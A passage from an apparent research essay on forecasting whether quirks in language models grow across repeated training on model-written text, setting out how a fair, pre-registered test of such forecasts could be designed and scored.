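Changing the reward has a similar effect. If someone starts picking the better of two answers before each round of training, and the quirk wins 55% of the time against answers without it, the end point rises from 7.5% to 8.7%. A new base model can change the whole curve. Nobody forecasting ChatGPT's goblin mentions from its behaviour in November 2025 could have known that OpenAI would retire the Nerdy personality four months later. A forecast can also make itself wrong, because a developer who expects an annoying habit to grow may remove it.

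When a curve has several end points, small differences near a threshold determine which one is reached. In the earlier example, a model at 31% and one at 33% are hard to tell apart with 1,000 answers each, but the quirk stops growing in the first and ends near 72% in the second. A forecast near the threshold should therefore give a probability for each outcome.

Quirks can also become more or less common by chance during training, even when the data don't favour them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on data generated without any preference for an animal and found that their favourite animals still shifted. Some animals became more popular, some less, and some jumped briefly before falling back. The fluctuations were largest for animals the model already named often, with a correlation of 0.87 between starting rate and instability for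 models trained on number sequences. A common quirk may therefore seem to be growing or fading when training is only causing random fluctuations.

### A fair test

For a convincing test, forecasters would first publish a dated registration specifying the base model, the training data, the share of human text, the sampling settings, any reward, and how to count each quirk. For every quirk, they would give a probability that it grows by more than a stated margin, a predicted rate after three generations, and a range for its end point. They would also define when a quirk has stopped changing, such as after three generations in a row with no change larger than chance would explain. If the developer later changed this setup, the forecast would be void, and the forecasters could not quietly revise it.

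Someone other than the forecasters should choose the quirks, preferably at random from a long list. Otherwise the forecasters can favour quirks they already understand, or add an exception afterwards, as Liu did with a threshold for exclamation marks. At least some of the models should come from a family that wasn't used to develop the method.

Each sequence needs many repeats with different random seeds. If a quirk were equally likely to grow or shrink, three runs would all go the same way a quarter of the time, but ten would do so only about once in 500. Parallel runs on fresh human text would show what repeated fine-tuning does by itself. Runs on model text without the quirk would show how much its rate drifts on its own.

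To test a predicted end point, researchers should start some sequences above it and others below, because a single rising sequence that seems to level off can't distinguish an end point from a pause. In the example with a slope of 0.6, the gap between sequences that start at 2% and 20% shrinks from 18 points to 1.4 after five generations. With a slope of 0.95, the gap would still be about 14 points.

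The forecasts must also beat simple predictions: that nothing will change, that the early trend will continue, that the quirk will return to the base model's own rate, or that it will grow as often as quirks did in past experiments. Accuracy alone is a poor score, because in the document-training trials by Roe and colleagues, a forecaster who always answered "it won't grow" would have been right 258 times out of 270 without knowing anything about the trait. Brier scores suit forecasts of whether a quirk grows. For forecasts of its rate, the error should be a ratio, so that predicting 1% instead of 2% counts as heavily as predicting 10% instead of 20%. Ranges given with 80% confidence should contain about 80% of the outcomes.

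Companies could run such a test without publishing their training data. An outside group could hold the sealed forecasts until after a launch, then release them with the counts, including those for quirks that did not grow.
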